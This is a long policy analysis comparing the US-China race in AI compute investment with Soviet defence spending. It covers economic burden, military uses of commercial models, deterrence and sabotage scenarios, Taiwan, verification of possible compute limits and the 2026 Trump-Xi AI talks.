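Brooks and Wohlforth make a better case that money mattered. They put defence at 15 to 20 percent of Soviet output in the early 1980s, at least four times the American level, and at about 40 percent of the state budget. Their figures show the burden rising in those years, while Noren's show it roughly steady, mostly because Brooks and Wohlforth use current prices. Their share therefore rises when weapons become more expensive relative to other goods, even if the army buys no more of them.

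They also count the cost of being a superpower. Soviet foreign aid alone took 2 percent of output at the start of the 1980s, and Moscow sold its East European allies oil and raw materials in return for goods that few others would have bought. The American economy had grown about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy for a decade. Before the First World War, the gap between German and British growth was slightly smaller, and Britain changed its foreign policy as a result.

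This argument is about why Gorbachev gave up the Cold War, which he could have done without losing the country. To explain why the Soviet Union then collapsed, Noren points to bad luck and bad policy. Oil prices dropped after 1985. The Chernobyl nuclear accident followed in 1986 and an earthquake in Armenia in 1988, and four years of poor weather reduced farm output by about 6 percent. Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol cut tax revenue. By 1988 the budget deficit had reached roughly 9 percent of output.

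Reform did more damage to the Soviet Union than military spending did. Gorbachev loosened central planning before markets could replace it, so shortages spread, and a freer press let people complain about them openly. In 1991 the republics refused to support the central budget, and their borders broke up supply chains that had served the whole country. Heavy military spending made these problems harder to survive, but the Soviet Union had carried the same defence burden since the 1950s without collapsing.

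### AI investment as a share of output

China's GDP was 107.11 trillion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). At that pace, the full-year total would be about 143 trillion yuan, though it will probably be slightly higher because the fourth quarter is usually the largest.

American output was about $31 trillion in 2025. It grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent after inflation in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A figure of $32 trillion for 2026 is close enough for a comparison.

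| | Annual spending | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| China, AI infrastructure, 2026 | 932 billion yuan | about 0.65% |
| United States, data centres, 2026 | about $800 billion | about 2.5% |
| Soviet Union, defence, late 1980s | | 15–17% (CIA) |

The United States is spending almost four times as large a share of its output on AI as China is. Companies pay for most of this in both countries. China's draft plan for state-led data centres would cost 400 billion yuan a year on average, or 0.28 percent of output, even if taxpayers recovered none of it.

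To reach 15 percent of output, Chinese AI investment would have to be 23 times this year's level. Rhodium Group expects it to grow by 39 percent in 2027. If investment kept growing at that rate and the economy at its recent 5.6 percent a year, before adjusting for inflation, investment would reach 15 percent of output in about eleven years. Few investment booms last that long, and chip shortages would probably end this one much sooner.

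Greenslade's point about opportunity cost applies here too. China can now divert building work with little loss to other projects, because so much other construction has stopped. Official figures reported by 中国网 in *中国发布丨国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026) show that fixed investment fell 7.2 percent, or about 2.6 trillion yuan, in the first nine months of 2026, and investment in property development fell 20.6 percent. The increase in AI investment over the whole year, about 470 billion yuan, would offset less than a fifth of the total fall. But a state programme would take advanced chips and the engineers who can make them from private companies, much as the Soviet military took scientists from civilian industry.

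### What the money buys

Much of the money spent on compute is not a burden in the way that money spent on missiles is, because a busy data centre can pay for itself and may make the rest of the economy more productive, while a missile earns nothing. An idle data centre, however, is close to worthless, whereas an unused missile still serves its purpose as a deterrent.

The income has to come quickly, though, because chips age much faster than missiles or buildings. Suppose the buildings last 20 years, the chips and servers last five, and costs divide as in ChinaTalk's comparison of an American and a Chinese data centre. Chinese companies would need to earn about 136 billion yuan a year above their running costs to recover their 2026 investment. If the chips last only three years, they would need 216 billion. The figures for American companies are about $110 billion and $172 billion. These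 sums exclude profit, and investment in 2027 will add to them.

Fast ageing also makes a compute race expensive. If chips last five years, a country has to replace a fifth of them every year to keep the same number working. But fast ageing makes overspending easier to stop. If Beijing or Microsoft halved its investment, it would save money almost at once. The Soviet Union could not save as quickly, because it had millions of soldiers, whole cities of arms workers and an empire to support.

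### Whether America is the likelier overspender

Spending 2.5 percent of output is not ruinous in itself. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *American Grand Strategy* (2015) argues that the American economy carried a far higher defence burden in the Cold War without harm to its performance. That burden was about 6 percent of output in the mid-1980s and higher in the 1960s. But Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan complained in 1990 that the United States had turned itself into a debtor nation to pay for arms against a country whose home front was collapsing.

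The strain shows in free cash flow, which has shrunk at big technology companies in both China and the United States. Rhodium Group found that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Capital expenditure understates how much cash AI is absorbing. In the second quarter, Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments on top of its 59 billion of capital expenditure.

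Chinese companies have less to fall back on than American companies. Their AI revenues are much lower, and the shopping and advertising businesses that support them depend on households whose spending is barely growing. Retail sales of goods rose by only 1 percent in the first nine months of the year. Chinese companies also depend more on selling shares, so a fall in the stock market could stop their expansion.

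The United States is therefore more likely to suffer a large, sudden loss. If half of this year's investment proved worthless, the loss would be about 1.25 percent of a year's output in the United States and a third of a percent in China. Shareholders and lenders would bear most of the loss and would stop funding further investment. The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is a precedent, ending with the bankruptcy of WorldCom and other companies. Unused chips, however, would not remain useful for decades as the unused fibre-optic cables did.

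In China, a slower failure is more likely. Private investors there can also lose confidence, but officials who have promised a certain amount of computing capacity may keep paying for data centres after customers fail to appear.

### Local debt and overcapacity

Chinese local governments are poorly placed to absorb such losses. For years they financed themselves by selling land to property developers, but income from these sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024. Many had also set up companies to borrow off their books. The finance ministry counted 14.3 trillion yuan of this hidden debt at the end of 2023, and outside estimates that include more of these companies' borrowing are several times higher. In November 2024 Beijing approved a plan to replace 10 trillion yuan of the hidden debt with official bonds at lower interest rates.

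The draft plan for data centres would add little to this debt. Even if governments borrowed the full 2 trillion yuan, that would equal about 1.4 percent of one year's national output. The length of the loans is more worrying than their size. A city that repaid one of the plan's special bonds in equal instalments over more than ten years would still owe over half of it after five years, when the chips might need replacing. If the data centre never had enough customers, the city would have to repay the rest from taxes or borrow again.

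China has overbuilt subsidised industries before. By 2024 its factories could make roughly twice as many solar panels a year as the whole world installed. Panel prices had more than halved in two years, several of the largest manufacturers were losing money, and five of them cut nearly a third of their workers that year. Scott Kennedy of CSIS estimated that the government gave the electric car industry about $231 billion of support between 2009 and 2023. Around 500 companies were making electric cars in 2019, and about 100 were left in 2023.

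That support averaged about $15 billion a year, close to the illustrative figure of $18 billion a year for the draft data-centre plan. Provinces competed to back local carmakers, as they now do with AI companies.

The Chinese state and investors lost a lot of money on solar and electric-car companies that disappeared, but the industries can hardly be called failures. China now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels, and in 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Foreign competitors suffered as well. The same could happen with subsidised AI if Chinese labs and data centres lose money while their low prices take customers from American labs. China's waste would then also hurt the United States, even if no one in Beijing had planned it.

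China is less likely to repeat its solar overcapacity with AI compute for now, for two reasons. Chip shortages limit how much computing capacity it can build, whereas solar companies could buy all the machines they wanted. Surplus chips also become obsolete in storage, unlike solar panels, which can be kept until a buyer is found. Overcapacity is most plausible in data-centre buildings and in older, weaker chips, where China already has idle capacity.

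### Could Washington make China overspend?

In theory, compute suits a cost-imposing strategy much better than missile defence did. At Epoch AI's prices, China has to spend $3.40 on Huawei's chips to match the low-precision computing that one dollar buys from Nvidia. China's output is about two thirds of America's at current exchange rates. To match American compute with domestic chips, China would therefore have to spend about five times as large a share of its output as the United States, a gap that export controls help to maintain.

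The strategy works only if the rival tries to match the spending. The Soviet Union stopped trying within two years, once its engineers had found a cheaper option. Beijing has little reason to match American spending dollar for dollar as long as more efficient methods, and perhaps copying, keep Chinese labs within a few months of the leaders.

Wanting China to waste money on chips is also risky. Even an inefficient programme can eventually succeed, and American controls could then no longer hold back China's chip industry. Marshall wanted to steer Soviet money towards things that threatened the United States less, and it is hard to argue that advanced chip factories are among them.

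### Waste without collapse

The most that China could plausibly lose on AI in the next few years is small compared with what the Soviet Union spent on defence. If all the spending in the draft plan and half of all other AI investment at this year's level were wasted, the annual loss would be about 0.6 percent of output. The results would include empty buildings, outdated chips, bad bank loans and cuts to other city services. That would be a serious waste in a country with weak consumer demand and falling investment, but the government would still be able to pay its officials and shops would still be stocked.

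Soviet planners set prices and directed supplies, so when they lost control there was nothing to take their place. Chinese companies mostly buy and sell at market prices, and a data centre that fails doesn't interrupt the supply of food or steel. China also sells to the whole world. Its exports exceeded its imports by 6.5 trillion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, and its economy grew 4.6 percent over the same period. None of this rules out a political crisis in China, but AI spending near its present level would be an unlikely cause.

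China's experience more closely resembles the Soviet Union's long decline in returns to investment. By 1970 the CIA thought that returns to new Soviet investment were "strongly diminishing", and that even investing more would not maintain the existing growth rate. China has also relied on very high investment, much of it in property and infrastructure that now earns little. Data centres could also earn little, or they could help reverse the decline if AI makes Chinese factories and offices more productive, which is what Beijing says it wants the compute for. Soviet planners never achieved this with computers, and Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that spending too little on computing harmed the Soviet Union more than Star Wars did.

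## How far AI compute is military power

A data centre that loses money can still be worth building if it makes a country's armed forces stronger, and a rival would then have good reason to worry. A race in compute spending is an arms race only if compute is military power, or if the other country fears that it is. The Chinese and US armed forces already use commercial AI, but it is harder to tell how much stronger this makes them, because there are several steps between building a data centre and gaining an advantage in battle.

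### From data centre to battlefield

First, a lab trains a general model. This step takes most of the compute, and the military doesn't have to pay for it. Engineers then adapt the model by training it further on military documents and connecting it to maps, sensors and databases. Finally, the armed forces put it into service.

| Use | What the model does | Where compute matters most |
|---|---|---|
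| Intelligence | Translates, summarises, finds ships in satellite images | How much material it can search |
| Cyber operations | Finds flaws in software and writes attack tools | How strong the model is and how many copies work at once |
| Planning | Compares possible operations and allocates forces | Running large numbers of simulations |
| Weapons | Recognises targets and coordinates drones | Training, since a drone can carry only a small chip |

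Adapting an existing model takes little compute. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and for a model of a given size, the compute needed grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If an army adapted V3 with 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 1/148,000 as much data as the original training, so it would need fewer than 20 chip-hours, compared with 2.788 million for V3 itself. A typical Chinese computing voucher buys 140,000 chip-hours, far more than this would require. Some methods, such as having a model learn by trial and error in simulated battles, need much more compute.

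Running the model can also take little compute. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes Tianji, a model for mission planning and intelligence work that the Chinese company DataExa launched in 2023. The version with 130 billion weights apparently needs six of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. At two bytes each, the weights take up 260 gigabytes, which would fit in the 384 gigabytes of memory on six 64-gigabyte chips.

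The slower steps in turning AI into military power need little compute. American military software needs an "authorization to operate" before anyone can use it on a military network. CSET's *Reports*, a page from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this process a major barrier despite decades of reform. Military data is often secret and scattered across systems that don't work together. Testing is harder still, and the political scientist James Fearon points out in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that there is no real data for testing forecasts of events such as a war between the United States and China. A brilliant design for a drone swarm would still need factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree.

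These delays reduce the value of a short lead. If an army takes two years to put a model into service, it matters little that its supplier was three months behind. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote another chapter of the book, expects the delays to shrink because competition will make caution seem too great a disadvantage. Cyber operations may already be the exception, since a new model can start looking for software flaws before anything has to be manufactured.

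### What the Chinese military is asking for

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 requests related to AI from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted tools to detect American ships and submarines, predict political unrest and make deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the projects were experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, but they could not see classified documents.

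They also found that the PLA sees AI as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. This could backfire, because officers who struggle to plan may also struggle to recognise a bad plan from an AI.

Many later requests involve Chinese commercial models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. McFaul and Bresnick describe several in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. One unit wanted DeepSeek for translation and flight-path analysis, and another wanted it to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A third, in Anhui, wanted a cyber operations training ground with "intelligent attack" functions.

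Requests for AI systems don't show that the systems work. A Reuters review in the Taipei Times (2025) could not establish whether all the products it found had been built. Sun (2026), in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, describes 100 Trust, a company with 266 employees that won some of the PLA's largest DeepSeek contracts. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from bidding for a year because it had submitted false documents. Sun also cites researchers in Xi'an whose DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they thought would take human planners 48 hours. That speed doesn't show that the assessments were good.

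Whether private companies seem to dominate depends on how one counts. Sun reports that nearly three quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two AI contracts were nontraditional suppliers with no declared state ownership. But *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, the CSET paper that data comes from, reports that state-owned companies and research institutions with old ties to the PLA still lead, making up 11 of the top 15 winners.

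### Whether the PLA uses subsidised compute

The PLA benefits from civilian compute whenever it downloads an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek has already paid for the training, so any public money that made the training cheaper has also helped the PLA, even if the PLA never uses a subsidised data centre itself.

There is less evidence about the PLA's direct use of civilian data centres. McFaul and Bresnick describe a July 2024 request by a PLA unit to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. (A core is one of the many small processors inside a chip, so this is much less than 10 million chip-hours.) The request does not show who provided the compute or whether the state had subsidised it. Sun argues that export controls have made military suppliers more dependent on Huawei's chips and on the state that promotes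 them. Sun also infers that these suppliers seek PLA contracts partly to show their loyalty.

The PLA also buys chips for itself. Costello (2026) traced a network of 374 companies and institutions involved in such purchases in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, the same research found 540 requests for specific chip models between 2019 and 2025, nearly half of them for the A100 or its reduced version, the A800. The PLA evidently wants American chips, even though Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that it "simply can't rely" on them.

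Confirmed purchases of restricted American chips are tiny. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, for $1.7 million, and used their academic status to hide ties to the military and intelligence services. The true number is probably higher, because buyers often conceal the chips in larger orders. Many of the uses the PLA describes in its requests don't need thousands of chips, so export controls that leave a commercial lab short of chips may still let the PLA get enough.

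McFaul and Bresnick nevertheless think the controls weaken the PLA, because it depends on models from commercial labs, and those labs need American compute. This is the best argument for treating civilian compute as a military matter. It applies mainly to tasks for which an older model isn't good enough.

### American military use

The US military also buys most of its AI from companies. Its Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other data to help officers find targets and plan operations. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Two months later it awarded the contracts to OpenAI and three other labs. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini.

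Even if the Pentagon paid all four labs the maximum in one year, the $800 million would be a thousandth of this year's American data-centre investment. Classified contracts may add a lot, but military demand would have to be hundreds of times larger than these contracts to explain the construction boom. Wallace defines an arms race in terms of military budgets, and neither country's known purchases of AI come close to meeting that definition.

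In a September 2026 report for CSET, Andrew Lohn argues that winning an AI race doesn't guarantee any military benefit. A country also needs what he calls a theory of victory, an account of how better AI would lead to winning a war. American and Chinese spending plans for data centres seldom include one. Some American strategists do have one, but it depends on AI far stronger than today's.

### Could a lead in AI undo nuclear deterrence?

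Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back. If a country can destroy its attacker's cities even after a surprise attack, nobody gains by attacking it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think a large lead in AI could let a country take this ability away from its rivals. AI might locate submarines in a "transparent ocean", find mobile missile launchers, or guide defences that shoot down any surviving missiles. The leader would then have a "strategic monopoly" on power. Even without one, it might achieve "subnuclear dominance", for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a rival's power grids and other infrastructure. Superintelligence would also speed up all later military research, so a rival that countered one weapon would soon face another.

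The hardest step to defend in this argument is from inventing a weapon to having a working arsenal. Hendrycks and colleagues present these weapons as possibilities. A state would still have to build the sensors and interceptors in large numbers and trust them to work the first time they were used.

Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers, any one of which could destroy a city, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 37 percent chance of destroying all of them (0.99^100). To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a 99.9 percent chance against each launcher.

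Fearon argues that countermeasures would keep such an attack from ever looking safe. A country can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide submarines in large lakes. If the attacker's missile defence became perfect, the country could smuggle in small bombs, as others smuggle drugs. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

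The calculation treats the launchers as separate targets, but a cyberattack on the command system could disable all of them at once. Disconnecting the system from outside networks is supposed to prevent this, but Fearon admits he is "not sure what could be done" if AI could manipulate the people inside. Defences may also come too late, since decoys and new submarines take years and, as he accepts, politics and organisation determine how fast a country responds. He answers that the attacker also needs years to build its weapons, which holds unless AI speeds up factories as much as research. Rendall and colleagues add that being hard to imagine does not make a threat improbable.

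Other researchers doubt that a lead would last long enough to be used. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the Soviet Union stole key secrets from the Manhattan Project, and that spies could now copy a model's weights. *Against racing to AGI* makes a similar case. But a thief also needs chips to run the stolen model. If compute were split between the two countries in proportion to this year's investment, the United States could run almost six copies of a model for every Chinese copy. Theft would help China catch up in the quality of its models but not in the number it could run. If the original model was improving itself, the stolen copy could also soon be out of date.

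Fearon is more convincing about the near future, because the countermeasures he describes mostly use things that already exist, while the weapons that would defeat them don't. But he expects nuclear powers to respond to even a partial weakening of their deterrent, and some of their responses would be dangerous. The US and China could therefore spend heavily on an arms race that neither can win.

### Why compute is harder to read than missiles

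A data centre, unlike a missile, can serve both shops and armies. Brundage gives three reasons why even an exact count of chips would not show how dangerous a rival is: the company or country hosting the chips may not control them, outsiders can't easily verify what the chips are doing, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

Suppose an American analyst knows that a Chinese company has exactly 100,000 chips. The analyst doesn't know whether the chips are in use 30 or 60 percent of the time, whether 10 or 50 percent of that work is training, or whether the company's methods are up to three times as efficient as they look. The highest estimate of useful training is then 30 times the lowest (2 × 5 × 3). These ranges are illustrative, but the uncertainty is similar in scale to the American overestimate of Soviet missiles in 1960. The analyst also doesn't know whether the resulting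 model will help the PLA.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. States clearly can't tell whether a rival is building compute for attack or defence. Whether AI makes attack easier depends on the type of warfare. Hendrycks and colleagues see a strong advantage for attackers in biological weapons and in cyberattacks on infrastructure. Fearon guesses that AI would favour the defender in a land war, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons would make them easier to find and hit.

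A commercial purpose therefore does little to reassure the rival. If China Mobile builds a data centre for factories and hospitals, American planners know that the PLA could later use it or the models it produces. Chinese planners can see American labs signing contracts with the Pentagon. They can also read Dario Amodei's 2024 essay calling on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Katzke and Futerman quote as a reason for China to worry. Each government can treat the other's commercial investment as preparation for war. The American rule on renting chips abroad already limits Chinese companies' access to compute, whether they want it for weapons or for customer service.

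### Attacks on data centres

A state that believes a rival is about to gain decisive power may want to stop it by force. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues expect similar thinking about AI and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In their view, any state that sought a monopoly on superintelligence would have to expect sabotage. Rivals could begin by spying, then corrupt the training process or attack the cooling systems with malware, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. The threat of sabotage might deter every state from trying.

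*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence under this scheme would become dangerously unstable if labs learned to protect themselves against hackers and saboteurs, because only the threat of missiles would be left.

Katzke and Futerman cite the risk of attack as a reason not to race. They assume, as supporters of a race do, that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. The leader won't stay ahead if spies can steal the work, and if they can't, the rival has a strong reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the work is finished. The rival would hold back only if it failed to understand what was at stake, didn't know how far the leader had got, or thought it could still win. This reasoning follows from the assumption of a decisive advantage, but Katzke and Futerman don't defend that assumption. If Fearon is right, there is much less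 reason either to race or to attack.

Whether a government would attack to stop a rival's AI programme depends on what its leaders believe about AI. Let q be the chance that the rival will gain decisive power if left alone, s the chance that an attack would prevent this, and r the chance that the attack would start a nuclear war. If the government considers both outcomes equally bad, attacking makes sense only if s × q is greater than r. If s is 0.5 and r is 0.1, q has to exceed 0.2. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction would never estimate q that high, but one that has watched a rival's AI improve itself for a month might.

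In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge a preventive war over AGI to be unlikely. They think a country trying to preserve its AGI monopoly would be more likely to start such a war than a country trying to prevent a monopoly. The newsletter Import AI concludes from their work that explaining powerful AI to politicians may make war more likely.

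In September 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which raised the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI first. CNAS promoted the report in *Sharper* (2026) ahead of a visit by Xi Jinping. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), critics widely called the idea reckless.

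Data centres have already been targets in an ordinary war: in March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the largest AI campuses to become high-value targets in future wars. But Iran was already at war, and the countries it attacked had no nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would be far riskier, and it wouldn't destroy copies of an AI model stored elsewhere.

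### Taiwan

The most important target may be the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would deprive the United States and its allies of most of their new AI chips. Huawei might keep producing, because its chips come mostly from factories in mainland China, but it produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. The full effect would take years to appear, because existing chips would go on working and TSMC has begun to make some of Nvidia's processors in Arizona. China would lose too, since its companies rent a lot of Nvidia compute abroad and would face sanctions.

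The more chips China can make at home, the less it would lose from a war that closes Taiwan's factories, so Chinese subsidies for chipmaking have a military significance that computing vouchers lack. American export controls also reduce what China would lose, because they have already deprived it of the best chips TSMC makes. US subsidies for factories in Arizona reduce American dependence on Taiwan, which might make the United States steadier in a crisis or less willing to defend the island.

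Chips would not necessarily be the reason for an invasion. Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, and TSMC's factories would probably not survive a war in working order. AI could also affect the fighting. Fearon notes that American bases and ships in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and better targeting could help China disable them at the start of an attack. He thinks the United States can protect its own missiles there by moving and hiding them, as nuclear powers do, if it starts early enough.

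## Whether the two governments could agree on limits

The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their nuclear weapons while each still had thousands ready to fire at the other. They did so with little trust, because each could check most of what the other promised. A similar agreement on AI would depend on whether the United States and China could check each other's compute, and on whether either wants a limit.

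### What made the Cold War treaties workable

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which froze the number of launchers each had for long-range missiles. Launchers suited a treaty because they were large, expensive and slow to build, so satellites could count them and neither country had to let inspectors in. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

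START, a treaty the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each country to 6,000 nuclear warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. Satellites could not check all of these limits, so the two countries also exchanged detailed lists of their weapons, allowed twelve types of inspection and let each other's monitors stay at the gates of certain missile factories. When the United States scrapped B-52 bombers, it cut them up and left the pieces in the open for three months so that satellites could see them.

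The US and Soviet nuclear arsenals were also roughly equal when serious talks began. President Johnson had proposed a freeze in January 1964, when the United States was far ahead, and the Soviet Union refused. Talks opened in November 1969, after the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in land-based missiles.

### What inspectors could count

Large data centres are the easiest part of an AI build-up to find. They need substations, power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and outsiders already estimate the capacity of individual sites, as Cottier did for Huawei's data centre at Horinger. But power use is only a rough guide to computing capacity. In ChinaTalk's comparison, Nvidia's systems get almost twice as much usable computing as Huawei's from the same power supply, so an inspector would also need to know which chips a site uses.

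Chips would be a better unit to count because few factories can make them. Monitors at TSMC and SMIC could record most new AI processors as they left the factory, much as START's monitors did with missiles. Beijing would have good reason to refuse, since Washington could use the count to judge how well its export controls were working.

Chips already sold are harder to trace, as Nvidia found when it audited Megaspeed, its own customer.

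Even a complete list of chips would not show what the chips were calculating. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show which training run each record came from. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a banned project. If inspectors check 300 chips, their chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. But the method fails if the company keeps the 1,000 chips off the list. Labs might also fear that inspectors would steal their weights.

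### Better algorithms and rented chips

SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile. A limit on compute would have the same weakness, because labs could get more out of each chip. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a lab with a fixed amount of compute could do 27 times as much after three years. To hold AI at the same level, the US and Chinese governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would first have to agree on how fast methods were improving.

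A treaty would have to specify whose limit covers the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If it counted chips by location, Nvidia chips that Alibaba uses in Malaysia would not count towards China's limit. If it counted them by user, inspectors would need the cloud companies' customer records. Licence applications under the American rule of November 2026 could provide some of those records, but Washington wrote the rule to restrict China, so Beijing is unlikely to accept the applications as a neutral source.

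### Whether state control would help inspectors

China's national computing network could make the country's computing capacity easier to verify. With the network's marketplace and the promised monitoring platform, Beijing could give inspectors a fairly complete list to start from, as Moscow did under START. The national total that officials publish would help less, because it doesn't separate idle chips from busy ones or old chips from new.

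The US government has no such register. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. American companies do publish their spending, and their building permits are often public, so Chinese analysts can learn a lot without inspections.

Inspectors who relied on the Chinese network would be relying on data from the government they were meant to check. The network also makes it easier to move a task to another site before inspectors arrive. Training a large model is difficult to spread over distant data centres because the chips must constantly exchange data, but companies can easily spread out inference. If state-owned China Mobile runs a data centre for both hospitals and the PLA, Beijing could also call the whole site a military secret.

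### An uneven balance

Parity is the condition furthest from being met. China is so far behind the United States in investment and chip production that an equal ceiling at today's American level would take years to start restraining it, while a freeze at each country's current level would keep it far behind.

Countries have occasionally agreed to unequal limits. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. The limits held for more than a decade, but many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

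Negotiators could also trade one kind of advantage for another. In the Cold War the Soviet Union had bigger missiles and the United States had better bombers. China now has far more electricity than the United States, and its models are only a few months behind. A limit on model capability would therefore start closer to parity than a limit on chips, but it would be much harder to verify.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

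Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Just before the Washington meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held talks in New York that China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue between the countries (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The dialogue was the first under Trump, but officials had also met in Geneva in 2024, when Biden was president.

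The two leaders described their aims differently. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Both governments then published what they had agreed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), listed an AI dialogue, with another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two things, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House also said both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese ministry kept calling it AI.

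Neither government has explained which incidents it would report. On 17 November, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Bessent had raised expectations for Shenzhen in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The most specific result he announced afterwards was that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved. He told CNBC this on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

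China's published account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military AI. Xi and Biden had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more than nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

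| Subject | Who announced it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments | Agreed; first talks held in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Agreed; no public rules for using it |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | Both governments | Promised "as soon as possible" |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | United States | Expected before Shenzhen; no result announced |
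| Human involvement in major military action | United States | No published text |
| Limits on chips, data centres or models | Neither | None |

None of this restricts what either country may build or spend. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the Washington summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

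### Proposals from AI labs and Britain

At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are good enough (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

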